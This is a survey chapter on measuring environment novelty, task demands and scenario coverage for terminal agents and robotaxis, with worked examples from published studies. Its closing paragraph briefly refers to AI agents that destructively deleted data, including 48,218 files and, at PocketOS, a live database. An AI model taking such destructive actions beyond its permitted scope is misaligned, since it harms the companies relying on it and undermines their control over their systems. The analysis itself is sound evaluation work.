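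### Eight kinds of novelty

Doctor and colleagues wrote for SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some teams created novelties in test environments, and others built agents to detect them and adapt. The programme sorted novelties into eight levels to compare results from environments as different as board games and image recognition. The right-hand column applies these levels to a terminal agent.

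| Level | What is new | Example on a company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things that don't act on their own | An unfamiliar type of database |
| 2. Agents | Others that do | A second AI agent on the same server |
| 3. Actions | What those others do | The second agent starts restarting services |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Two services share one disk |
| 5. Interactions | How things affect each other | Deleting a file also deletes copies on laptops |
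| 6. Rules | Constraints on everything | All files become read-only at night |
| 7. Goals | What the others are trying to achieve | The second agent now tries to cut storage costs |
| 8. Events | Changes that no agent caused directly | A power failure interrupts an upgrade |

The teams also graded novelties as easy, medium or hard to adapt to, because a higher-level novelty isn't necessarily harder. For example, an agent may recover easily from a power failure at level 8 but do great damage because of an unfamiliar database at level 1.

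### Complexity with and without the agent

The intrinsic part of an environment's complexity doesn't depend on the agent. It covers everything in the environment and the paths that lead to completing a task. The extrinsic part depends on the agent's skills, goals, possible plans and method of scoring. For example, a rock in the road hardly matters to a robot bulldozer but can stop a robot vacuum cleaner.

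Doctor and colleagues estimate complexity with three kinds of measure. Dimensionality is the size of the space of possibilities, sparsity is how rare successful courses of action are, and diversity is how hard the environment is to summarise. They applied all three to CartPole, a game in which an agent balances a pole on a cart.

To measure dimensionality, Doctor and colleagues divided the cart's position and the pole's angle into 100 values each, and the two speeds into 10 each. This gives 100 × 10 × 100 × 10 = 1,000,000 states, and the measure is the base-10 logarithm of that number, 6. If they had used 1,000 positions for the cart, the measure would have been 7 for the same game. They acknowledge that the choice of how many values to use is somewhat arbitrary. A server has no natural list of states, so two engineers could easily get very different numbers for the same machine.

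For diversity, they used entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of observations of type $i$. If a server receives four commands equally often, the entropy is 2 bits. A second server that receives four completely different commands equally often also has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy therefore can't detect that every command on the second server is new.

The case study compares the standard game with two variants. One raises gravity from 9.8 to 250 metres per second squared, and the other lets the pole fall in any direction and adds moving balls. The Gini coefficient in the last row measures how unequal the scores of about 1,400 trained agents were, where 0 means they all scored the same.

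| Measure | Standard game | High gravity | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of action sequences that succeed | 11.7% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Entropy of the observations (bits) | 20.6 | 17.6 | 100.0 |
| Gini coefficient of agents' scores | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.026 |

All three measures clearly distinguished the three-dimensional game. High gravity barely changed the share of successful sequences, made the observations less diverse, and left the number of states the same. Yet earlier experiments had found that high gravity cut the average performance of a DQN (deep Q-network) agent, a standard kind of learning agent, by about 50%. If the company's servers differed from its test machines in the same way, the move would look almost harmless by these measures.

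The Gini coefficient also can't measure difficulty on its own, because it is equally low whether every agent succeeds or every agent fails.

Doctor and colleagues also ran a test that does measure difficulty. They trained DQN agents of different sizes at one strength of gravity, tested them at another, and recorded the smallest network that reached a given score. Agents needed more layers when gravity was higher, while lower gravity made less difference. But this test requires agents to act in the changed environment.

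Developers can sometimes reduce the complexity that an agent has to handle. The underwater vehicle that replanned in a loop at sea could do no useful task there until its developers simplified its sensor data with bounding boxes. Doctor and colleagues report that the existing planning software then worked in open water. The sea was just as complex as before, so measuring the sea alone would not have shown the improvement.

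### How hard a task is to learn

Reinforcement learning researchers have developed measures that relate more directly to success. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues introduced one in *Policy Information Capacity* (2021). They gave a neural network random weights many times over, ran each version for a number of episodes, and recorded the total rewards. The policy information capacity is the mutual information between the weights $\Theta$ and the reward $R$:

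$$I(\Theta; R) = H(R) - H(R \mid \Theta)$$

$H(R)$ is the entropy of the rewards across all versions, and $H(R \mid \Theta)$ is the average entropy within a single version. If half the versions always earn 1 and the other half always earn 0, $H(R)$ is 1 bit and $H(R \mid \Theta)$ is 0, so the capacity is 1 bit. If every version instead earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, both entropies are 1 bit and the capacity is 0, because the reward depends only on chance. The capacity is also 0 if every version always fails, since a learner then can't tell which version is better.

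Furuta and colleagues found that policy information capacity and a variant that focuses on near-optimal rewards correlated with how well trained agents performed on standard control tasks, and that these correlations were stronger than those of the alternatives they tested. Developers can calculate both measures without training an agent, so they can also use them to choose between versions of a reward.

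The effective horizon, from *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023), measures roughly how far ahead an agent must search to find the best next action. The agent tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions. It follows each sequence with several runs of random actions to estimate its value, and then takes the first action of the best sequence. If it needs $m_k$ random runs per sequence to choose reliably, and there are $A$ possible actions, the effective horizon is

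$$H = \min_k\,(k + \log_A m_k)$$

Suppose there are four actions, and looking one step ahead with 16 random runs per action is enough. The effective horizon is then at most 1 + log₄ 16 = 3, and each choice takes 4³ = 64 runs. An exhaustive search of a 20-step game would consider about a trillion action sequences.

Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the effective horizon for 155 environments from common benchmarks, in all of which the same action in the same state always had the same result. It predicted the performance of two standard learning algorithms better than earlier theoretical measures did. The algorithms tended to succeed where the action that looked best if later actions were random was also the best action for an expert, and to fail elsewhere.

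These two measures are much less useful for a terminal agent. Running random commands on a company's live servers would be unsafe, and even in a disposable copy, random commands would almost never complete a task. The policy information capacity would therefore be close to 0 and the effective horizon very long, even for tasks that a language model does easily. Both measures describe how hard it would be to learn a task from nothing, but a language model has already learned a great deal before deployment. Developers could sample commands from the model instead of choosing them at random, but the result would then describe that model as much as the environment.

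### Novelty as a change in ranking

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) uses the results of many agents to measure whether an environment is new. POET is an algorithm that generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and trains an agent on each course. To select new courses, it runs all its current and past agents on every candidate. It raises very low scores to a common minimum and lowers very high ones to a common maximum, so differences between agents that do very badly, or between agents that have all solved the course, don't affect the ranking. It then ranks the agents and scales the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5. The scaled ranks form the course's ranking vector, and a course is new if its vector is far from those of earlier courses.

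Suppose four agents score 80, 60, 40 and 20 on one course. On a second course they score 70, 50, 30 and 10. The second course is harder, but the order is the same, so the distance between the two vectors is 0. On a third course they score 20, 40, 60 and 80. This course is no harder than the first on average, but it is new because the order is reversed, which gives a distance of about 1.49 from the first.

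Enhanced POET kept producing and solving new courses after the original version had largely stalled. It also had a more flexible course generator, so the improvement can't be attributed to the ranking vector alone. Wang and colleagues used the vector to select courses, and it doesn't predict how often an agent will succeed.

A company could calculate something similar without letting any agent act on its servers. It could ask five agents to propose solutions to old support tickets, have engineers grade the proposals, and compare the agents' ranking on the tickets with their ranking on a benchmark. If the best agent on the benchmark came fourth on the tickets, the benchmark would be a poor guide to which agent to buy. But if every agent's success rate fell by 40 percentage points, the ranking would stay the same and the vector would show no novelty.

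### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each task on 18 demand scales instead of describing the whole environment. Eleven scales cover cognitive skills, such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, or how uncommon the task is, and volume, which is based on how long a competent person would take.

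Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, a task is at level 3 if a group of 1,000 people would almost certainly include someone who could do it, at level 4 if it would take a group of 10,000, and so on. A written rubric describes every level and gives three examples of each. GPT-4o reads the rubric and the task, reasons step by step, and scores the task with a whole number. A separate figure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

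Five of the researchers checked the ratings on 900 examples, with three checking each example. Before they discussed their ratings, agreement among the researchers averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. GPT-4o's agreement with the ratings they settled on after discussion averaged 0.86.

Atypicality comes closest to measuring novelty. Zhou and colleagues included it because a model may answer a question correctly only by having seen something similar in training. But the rating is GPT-4o's estimate of how likely the task is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. It doesn't use the training data of the model being tested, and it is the same for every model. A task that involves a company's own deployment script would be rated atypical even for an agent that had used the script successfully for a year.

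### From a profile to a prediction

Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and gave them to 15 language models. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they kept only questions on which no other demand was higher. At level 2 for logical reasoning, for example, they left out a question that also needed level 5 medical knowledge, since a wrong answer might have had nothing to do with reasoning. They then fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers at each level:

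$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{a(d - \theta)}}$$

where $d$ is the demand, $a$ is the steepness of the curve and $\theta$ is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. If the steepness were 1, it would have a 79% chance of success at level 3 and a 33% chance at level 5. The 18 abilities together form the model's profile.

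The profile can explain a failure. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the second demand exceeds its ability. If that demand is for knowledge, the company may be able to reduce it by giving the agent the right documentation.

Zhou and colleagues used an assessor, a separate model that estimates the chance of success before the language model attempts the task. Their assessor is a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, and it takes the 18 demands and the unguessability as input. They trained one assessor for each language model on that model's past results, and compared these with assessors that used the text of the question directly. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC (here, the chance that the assessor gives a success a higher probability than a failure),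 then the calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual success rates).

| Assessor's input | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.75 / 0.04 |
| Full text, with a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 / 0.04 | 0.79 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.12 |
| Average of the word features | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.11 |

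On familiar tasks, the demand levels had little advantage over the fine-tuned language model except in calibration. On unfamiliar tasks, they had a higher AUROC. The word features did slightly worse than guessing on withheld benchmarks, presumably because the assessor had learned which words appeared in easy questions in the training benchmarks.

The averages, which give more weight to more accurate models, hide large differences between models. The AUROC of the demand-based assessor fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on withheld benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the results are weaker because the benchmarks cover few of the possible combinations of demands and contain too few questions that are hard enough for the best models. The shortage of hard questions is a bigger problem for the models of 2026,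 which are much stronger than o1, so the scales need levels above 5 to find where those models fail.

Company servers probably differ more from these benchmarks than the benchmarks do from one another. All the questions were text with an answer that a language model could check, and Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with several valid answers. Few of the questions resembled an agent's work. A terminal agent may run forty commands for one request, and a mistake in the third can make all the later ones harder. It is not known whether the calibration error would stay at 0.04 on company servers.

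### Profiles for workplace tasks

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, adapted the method for employers. They started with their own list of 18 capabilities, such as planning and working memory, and dropped two because GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash gave different ratings for them. They merged the rest into eight groups of capabilities that tended to occur together, then profiled six AI systems on 19,535 benchmark questions.

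Rating real work on the same scales is "rarely feasible", according to Prunty and colleagues, because employees would have to rate every task or companies would need datasets of their work that usually don't exist. The researchers asked 410 employees a simpler question instead. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job, imagined a robot helper for each, and divided 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. The average points give each capability a weight $w_k$, and an AI system's suitability $S$ for an activity is

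$$\log S = \sum_k w_k c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the logarithm of the system's capability. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 4.90 for integrating and controlling information and 4.25 for planning. Gemini 3 Flash had 5.06 and 2.37. If an activity put 60% of the weight on the first and 40% on the second, Pro would score 4.64 and Flash 3.98.

Those scores can rank the two systems, but they aren't probabilities of success. The employees rated how important planning was, not how much planning a task requires. Planning may be the most important part of both a routine backup and a migration of the whole customer database, and the two would then get the same score. A company can't use such a score to let an agent do the backup alone but require approval for the migration.

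The results also varied little between activities. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18, because employees in very different jobs gave most weight to the same few capabilities. When Prunty and colleagues applied the method to 35 employees of one company, they identified communicating and researching as the best opportunities for AI. The systems scored relatively low on problem solving and computer use, which were important activities. The researchers checked that the method could recover the known profiles of simulated agents, but they didn't compare its scores with how well AI systems did the work.

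Prunty and colleagues profile models alone, whereas a company deploys a model with tools, memory and surrounding software. They point out that a monitor that keeps track of things in the background can make up for a model that does this poorly.

Capability isn't the only thing that matters, either. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, measured propensities, which are tendencies such as taking risks or answering without knowing the answer. More capability normally helps, but too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. They therefore gave each task an acceptable range from $b_l$ to $b_u$. Apart from a scaling factor, the chance that a model with propensity $\theta$ succeeds is

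$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The first factor is small if the propensity is too low, and the second if it is too high. In one of their examples, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500.

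Propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either alone. The tasks were multiple-choice questions designed to be easy, so that mistakes would mostly reflect the propensity. Still, the idea of a range fits the move from test machines to live servers well. An agent that tries a risky command to see what happens may finish more tasks in a container that resets afterwards. The same request on a live database may require the same knowledge and reasoning but much more caution.

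### Rating a company's tasks in advance

Demand scales are the most practical of these measures for a company that wants to assess an environment's complexity before the agent acts. Prunty and colleagues' objection is weaker for terminal work than for most jobs, because support tickets and command logs are already written records of the work. A language model can rate several thousand of these records without access to the live servers.

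The company would also need an assessor for its agent. To train one, the company could rate the tasks in the agent's own tests and record which ones the agent completed. The ratings would also show where the assessor's predictions are least reliable. If a fifth of the tickets need level 5 knowledge and the tests stop at level 3, the assessor can only guess at those tickets because it has no relevant results to learn from.

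Engineers could check the rest by marking the agent's proposals on a sample of tickets. Suppose the assessor predicts 85% success on 200 tickets and the engineers accept 140 proposals, or 70%. The assessor is overconfident by 15 percentage points, far more than chance would explain in a sample of that size. The company could then retrain the assessor on the marked tickets.

Like the methods that estimate accuracy without correct answers, an assessor assumes that tasks with the same ratings are equally likely to succeed in both environments. It would therefore predict the same success rate for "Clean up the old logs" at a company that deletes old logs and at one that archives them. It would help to add the company's rules, the agent's permissions and a list of connected services to the text before rating it, but this would only account for conditions that someone has written down.

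## Measuring how much of an environment has been tested

Before a robotaxi company enters a new city, it can list the situations the car may meet there and check which of them appear in its training or test data. Scenario coverage is the share of the listed situations that appear. To make the list, engineers usually divide the operational design domain (ODD), the written description of the conditions the car is designed for, into factors and values. Weather, for example, is a factor whose values might be dry, light rain, heavy rain and fog.

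Ten factors with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A car driving nonstop and meeting a different combination every minute would need about two years to get through them, and an eleventh factor with four values would make it eight. Full coverage is therefore infeasible for any realistic list of factors, and the company also can't produce conditions such as fog on demand.

Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, settles for smaller combinations. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720. They form 120 groups of three, with 64 combinations each, which makes 7,680. Every scenario contains 45 of the 720 pairs at once, so a few dozen well-chosen scenarios can include all of them. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*,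 define the $t$-way coverage of a dataset $D$ as

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where $D^t$ is the set of combinations of $t$ values that occur in the data and $U^t$ is the set of all valid ones. Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, gives an example with four yes-or-no factors and four tests. The factors have 24 pairs of values, and the tests include 19 of them, so the pair coverage is 0.79. The same tests include only 4 of the 16 complete combinations.

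The argument for testing only small combinations of factors comes from ordinary software. NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, studied 15 years of medical device recalls. Of the software faults, 65% involved only one factor and 96% involved at most two. Faults in other software, such as browsers and databases, often involved more factors, but NIST has never seen a failure that required more than six.

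Kuhn leaves open whether this holds for autonomous systems. The conditions a programmer writes, such as "pressure below 10 and volume above 300", involve a few factors each, while a neural network computes its answer from all its inputs at once. If a robotaxi's failures involved up to six of the ten factors, the company would have to cover 860,160 combinations, which would take at least 4,096 scenarios.

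### Combinations that the training data lack

A company that moves a car from one city to another cares less about all possible combinations than about those that occur in the new city and not in the training data. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure for this, the set difference combinatorial coverage:

$$\text{SDCC}^t(T,S) = \frac{|T^t \setminus S^t|}{|T^t|}$$

The numerator counts the combinations that occur in the deployment data $T$ but not in the training data $S$. Suppose records from the new city contain 600 pairs of values, and 570 of them also occur in the training data. The other 30, such as "tram stop" with "night", are new, so the difference is 30/600 = 0.05. It would still be 0.05 if the car met those 30 pairs on every trip, because the measure doesn't depend on how often a combination occurs.

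Lanus and colleagues tried the measure on a model that detected aeroplanes in satellite images, using 21,151 images of Southern California and 10,849 of Northern California. They described each image by 12 features with three values each. A model trained on the southern images lost accuracy on the northern ones, but a model trained on the smaller northern set lost none on the southern ones. Consistent with this, 12% of the pairs of feature values in the northern images were missing from the southern set, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set.

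Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues write in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that the measure could have predicted the outcome. But the experiment compares only two transfers between one pair of datasets, so a random guess would have had a 50% chance of picking the worse one. Kuhn also says the link between the difference and accuracy needs much more study.

Cody and colleagues tested the link on handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits, then rotated the images by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, the image's brightness, and which of 25 regions it falls in. The regions are equal squares on a map of the images after a second network, an autoencoder, compressed them.

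| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in the rotated images that training lacked | Training pairs that the rotated images lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

The share of new pairs, the obvious measure of novelty, stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Cody and colleagues base their claim of a correlation on the last column, the share of training pairs that no longer occurred. For a robotaxi, that would be the share of the old city's situations that the new city lacks, which would be large after a move from a snowy city to a dry one. This measure would also have been backwards for the aeroplanes, since 12% of the northern training pairs never occurred in the southern images, yet the northern model lost no accuracy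 there.

The measure was better at sorting single images. At 45 degrees, the network got 49% of the images with only familiar pairs right, and 18% of those with at least one new pair. But at 90 degrees, 6,848 of the 10,000 images contained only familiar pairs, and the network got 79% of them wrong.

These results also depended on the region factor, a square on an autoencoder's map that no engineer would have listed as a condition. Without that factor, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotation hardly changes the other three. Two of those three, the digit and its loop, come from the correct label, which a deployed system doesn't have.

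*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) describes the same dependence on the dataset and proposes a partial remedy, learning features that place different classes further apart. On six public datasets, this widened the gap in coverage between the data the classifier got right and the data it got wrong.

Developers can also test which factors matter. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024), a talk with the same title as the 2022 paper, describes experiments on RarePlanes, another collection of aircraft images. The researchers left certain values of a factor out of training and checked whether the model did worse on them. The type of landscape, the hour of day and the image resolution made a significant difference, while the camera angle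 did not. The season mattered for one of three measures of accuracy. The method takes a lot of resources because each test requires training a new model, but it would give a robotaxi company some evidence about which factors belong on its list.

The evidence conflicts on whether to collect the missing combinations as extra training data. According to the talk, a few images chosen by set difference improved a model more than the same number of random ones. In Cody and colleagues' experiment, mixing images with new pairs into a random sample made the retrained network worse, but adding images from the same regions of the map, whether or not they contained a new pair, made it better. On that evidence, a company that finds a gap at tram stops should record ordinary traffic around them as well as the missing combinations.

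### Coverage of the ODD and of the driving data

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) separates two types of coverage for scenarios that unfold over time, such as another car cutting in. Type I is how well the collected scenarios cover the ODD, and type II is how well they cover the driving data from which engineers extracted them. Type II coverage can be low if the data include situations that fit none of the engineers' categories.

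For type I, engineers attach tags from the ODD to each scenario and choose how many examples, $n$, they want of every tag in every category:

$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{tag}}(n) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \min\left(1, \frac{N_i}{n}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of tag-category combinations, and $N_i$ is the number of scenarios with combination $i$. Suppose a company wants ten examples of each combination and has 25 cut-ins in rain, 10 cut-ins with a truck nearby, 4 overtakings in rain and no overtakings with a truck nearby. Each combination counts for at most 1, so the coverage is (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0)/4 = 0.6.

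For type II, one of de Gelder and colleagues' three formulas counts the moments in the data that belong to some scenario:

$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{time}}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \min\big(n, M(t)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all recorded moments and $M(t)$ is the number of scenarios under way at moment $t$. With $n = 1$, the formula gives the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario. The other two formulas do the same for nearby vehicles. A car that comes close to the robotaxi without playing a main part in any scenario lowers the score.

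They applied the formulas to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, using 10 scenario categories and 18 tags. Tag coverage was 1 for $n = 10$. The rarest combination occurred 12 times, so $n = 13$ would have brought the score below 1. Time coverage was about 75%. In the remaining time, no other vehicle fitted a category, and adding a category for "no leading vehicle" would have raised the score to 100%.

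Both scores are easy to raise by changing the descriptions. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would give complete time coverage. The 18 tags described the types, positions and movements of vehicles, so a tag coverage of 1 was possible without any record of the weather. False detections also raise the scores. The formulas don't account for conditions outside the ODD that the car may still meet, which De Gelder and colleagues leave to future research.

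In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues show how much the result depends on the length of the list. They arranged the features of city driving in a tree, which removes impossible combinations such as a lane change on a single-lane road. They recorded 1,104 hours of simulated driving and calculated the coverage for several parts of the tree.

| Features on the list | Combinations that occurred |
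|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and amount of traffic | 97% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes, signs and other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The driving data are the same in every row. When the list included all features, 3,702 combinations never occurred, and more driving of the same kind would fill these gaps slowly. For the list in the fourth row, 15 combinations accounted for three quarters of the recorded segments. To make the gaps easier to interpret, Schallau and colleagues searched for pairs of features that never occurred together. They found, for example, that no car had met a stop sign in heavy traffic.

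A company with either of the two shortest lists would meet a 95% coverage requirement, while a company that had listed everything would fail it. There is no agreed threshold. De Gelder and colleagues leave suitable values to future work and expect them to depend on the tags and on $n$. In their 2024 talk, Lanus, Lee and Freeman propose using a model where it has "enough coverage" and alerting a person where it doesn't, but they give no figure for "enough".

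### A planner in an unfamiliar city

Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, come closest to the case of a robotaxi that changes cities. They estimate the competence of a trajectory planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, in a given scene $s$:

$$\text{Competence}(s) = \text{Coverage}(s)\cdot\big(1 - \text{Complexity}(s)\big)$$

The method turns each scene into a graph of lanes, crossings and road users, and searches it for nine patterns, such as the car itself entering a roundabout. Coverage is the number of training scenes with the same set of patterns divided by the desired number, capped at 1. Complexity rises with the variety of objects, the number of obstacles, and the speed and closeness of other road users. Competence is coverage multiplied by one minus complexity. If the training data contain 500 scenes with the same patterns and the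 company wants 2,000, coverage is 0.25, and with a complexity of 0.4, competence is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

Braat and colleagues trained a planner on data from Singapore and tested it on data from Boston. Its errors fell as competence scores rose, but the correlations were only between −0.09 and −0.10, so the scores explained about 1% of the variation. The share of paths that ended more than two metres off even increased between the lowest scores and the middle ones.

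Braat and colleagues mention two possible reasons. A planner can get an unfamiliar scene right, as it did when the correct move was to stay behind a stationary car, and the nine patterns may leave out things that matter. None of them records which side of the road cars drive on, for instance, so every similar junction in Singapore, where cars drive on the left, counts towards the coverage of a junction in Boston, where they drive on the right. The method labels scenes that match no pattern, such as a car park, as "unknown", and the Boston data contained 1,618 of these.

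Measuring coverage also requires labels for many recordings, and Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) report in *SCOUT* that a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label each scene. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to label 68 kinds of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across the car's path. They then trained a much smaller model, SCOUT, to predict the same labels from features that the car's software already computes. SCOUT's average F1 score was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the larger model, but it took 7.3 seconds per scene instead of 69.4.

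Most of the labels used as the human standard came from an automated tool, so these scores don't reflect any mistakes it made. False labels matter most for rare conflicts. Suppose a conflict occurs in 10 of 90,000 scenes and the model wrongly reports it in 0.1% of the others. The company would count about 100 examples when it had at most 10. Yildiz and colleagues tested how well SCOUT labels conflicts, but not whether cars fail more often in conflicts with few examples. Their list of conflicts comes from a study of human drivers, so it may miss some that robotaxis get into.

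### The chance of meeting something new

Coverage treats every missing combination alike, whether the car would meet it once a day or once a century. The missing mass is the probability that the next situation is of a kind not yet seen. The Good–Turing method estimates it from the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, $f_1$, among $n$ episodes:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

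If 40 kinds of scenario each occurred exactly once in 10,000 episodes, the chance that the next episode is of a new kind is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. This is because an episode picked at random from the 10,000 has a 0.4% chance of being the only one of its kind, and so of being new relative to the other 9,999. The next episode is in almost the same position, except that it is compared with 10,000 episodes instead of 9,999.

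Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to kinds that have occurred, but too rarely to learn from. Their blind-spot mass $B$ is the probability of meeting a kind with fewer than a chosen number of examples. A model's accuracy is then

$$\text{Acc} = (1-B)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{supported}} + B\,\text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}$$

If $B$ is 10% and the model is right 95% of the time on well-supported kinds of situation and 60% of the time on the others, its accuracy is 91.5%. Improving the model on the well-supported kinds cannot remove its errors on the others.

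Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95%, with a threshold of five examples, for both wearable motion sensors and hospital admissions. These figures are less informative than they look. The hospital data had only 275 admissions, sorted by detailed diagnosis code, so most codes could hardly have occurred five times. The calculation also uses each kind's share of the sample as its probability. This gives unseen kinds a probability of zero, although the Good–Turing method is meant to estimate the total probability of unseen kinds.

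The result again depends on how finely the list divides the environment. When Pal and colleagues divided the same 1,533 sensor recordings into 14, 44 and then 78 kinds, the blind-spot mass rose each time. A robotaxi company that treats "pedestrian crosses" as one kind of scenario will have few kinds that occurred only once. If it distinguishes pedestrians with prams, umbrellas and suitcases, it will have many more, and its estimate of the missing mass will rise even though the streets haven't changed.

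A record without failures gives a different bound, this one on the failure rate. If the car fails in each episode with probability $p$, the chance of no failure in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The chance of something new can still be 0.4%, because the car may handle most new situations without failing.

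For rare disasters, the bound requires an enormous amount of driving. To show that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive 300 million miles without one. Schallau and colleagues note that it isn't feasible to repeat that much failure-free driving for every new vehicle or software update.

Neither figure is reliable in a new city, because both assume that past and future episodes are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose the old city had no trams, 2% of episodes in the new one involve a tram stop, and the car fails in a tenth of those. The failure rate from tram stops alone is then 0.2%, nearly seven times the bound, and the chance that the first episode is of a new kind is at least 2% instead of 0.4%. Even within one city the episodes aren't fully independent, since the company learns much less from a hundred trips down the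 same street on one rainy afternoon than from a hundred trips spread over a year.

The company can start counting again in the new city, with a person at the wheel. If 25 of the first 500 episodes there are of kinds missing from the old data, about 5% of the new city's traffic is new to the car. This number is easier to act on than a set difference of 5% because it reflects how often each kind occurs. The count of failure-free trials also starts again, and after 500 of them the company can conclude only that the failure rate is below 0.6%.

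### Counting neurons

Safety standards for conventional software require tests to run through the paths in the code. That doesn't help with a neural network, which runs the same code on every input, so researchers have proposed counting the neurons that tests activate. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above some threshold. If a set of test drives activates 800 of 1,000 neurons, coverage is 80%, and a tester would look for inputs that activate the rest.

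Z. Li and three co-authors disputed the method in a 2019 paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. They argued that nearly all possible combinations of values belong to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the network, rather than to natural ones. In their first experiments with natural inputs, they also found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of errors it revealed.

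Cody and colleagues reply that their results on rotated digits "clearly falsify" those experiments. They measured no neurons, so their results don't settle the dispute. They argue that describing the data directly is equivalent to looking at a network's input layer, but their factors included the correct label and a region from a different network. They also used a set difference between two datasets, whereas the criticism concerned coverage of all possible combinations. They concede that the criticism may hold for existing neuron-based methods. Kuhn calls neuron coverage an indirect measure with an unclear relation to accuracy. A robotaxi company has no good reason to use neuron coverage to judge a new city until someone shows that it predicts errors on natural inputs.

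### Factors for a software agent

Robotaxi engineers can start from published lists. De Gelder and colleagues recommend the standards ISO 34503, which classifies the conditions in an ODD, and ISO 34504, which supplies matching tags. A company that installs a terminal agent on its servers would probably have to write its own list, which might start like this:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Action | Read, edit, install, delete |
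| Permissions | Read only, own folder, whole machine, other machines |
| Data | Test copy, live with a separate backup, live without one |
| Size of the data | Under 1 GB, up to 1 TB, more |
| Text encoding | UTF-8, UTF-16, other |
| Links between folders | None, within the machine, to other machines |
| Network | None, internal, internet |
| Who else is at work | Nobody, employees, other agents |

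These eight factors have 11,664 complete combinations and 295 pairs. If every benchmark task runs on a test copy with nobody else on the machine, 88 of the pairs go untested, and adding similar tasks can't raise pair coverage above 70%. The list also fits the accidents described earlier. The agent that deleted 48,218 files combined "delete" with links between folders, and the one at PocketOS combined "delete" with permissions that reached the live database. This isn't evidence that the list is complete, because several of its factors came from those accidents. Before September 2026, few companies would have thought to list links between folders.

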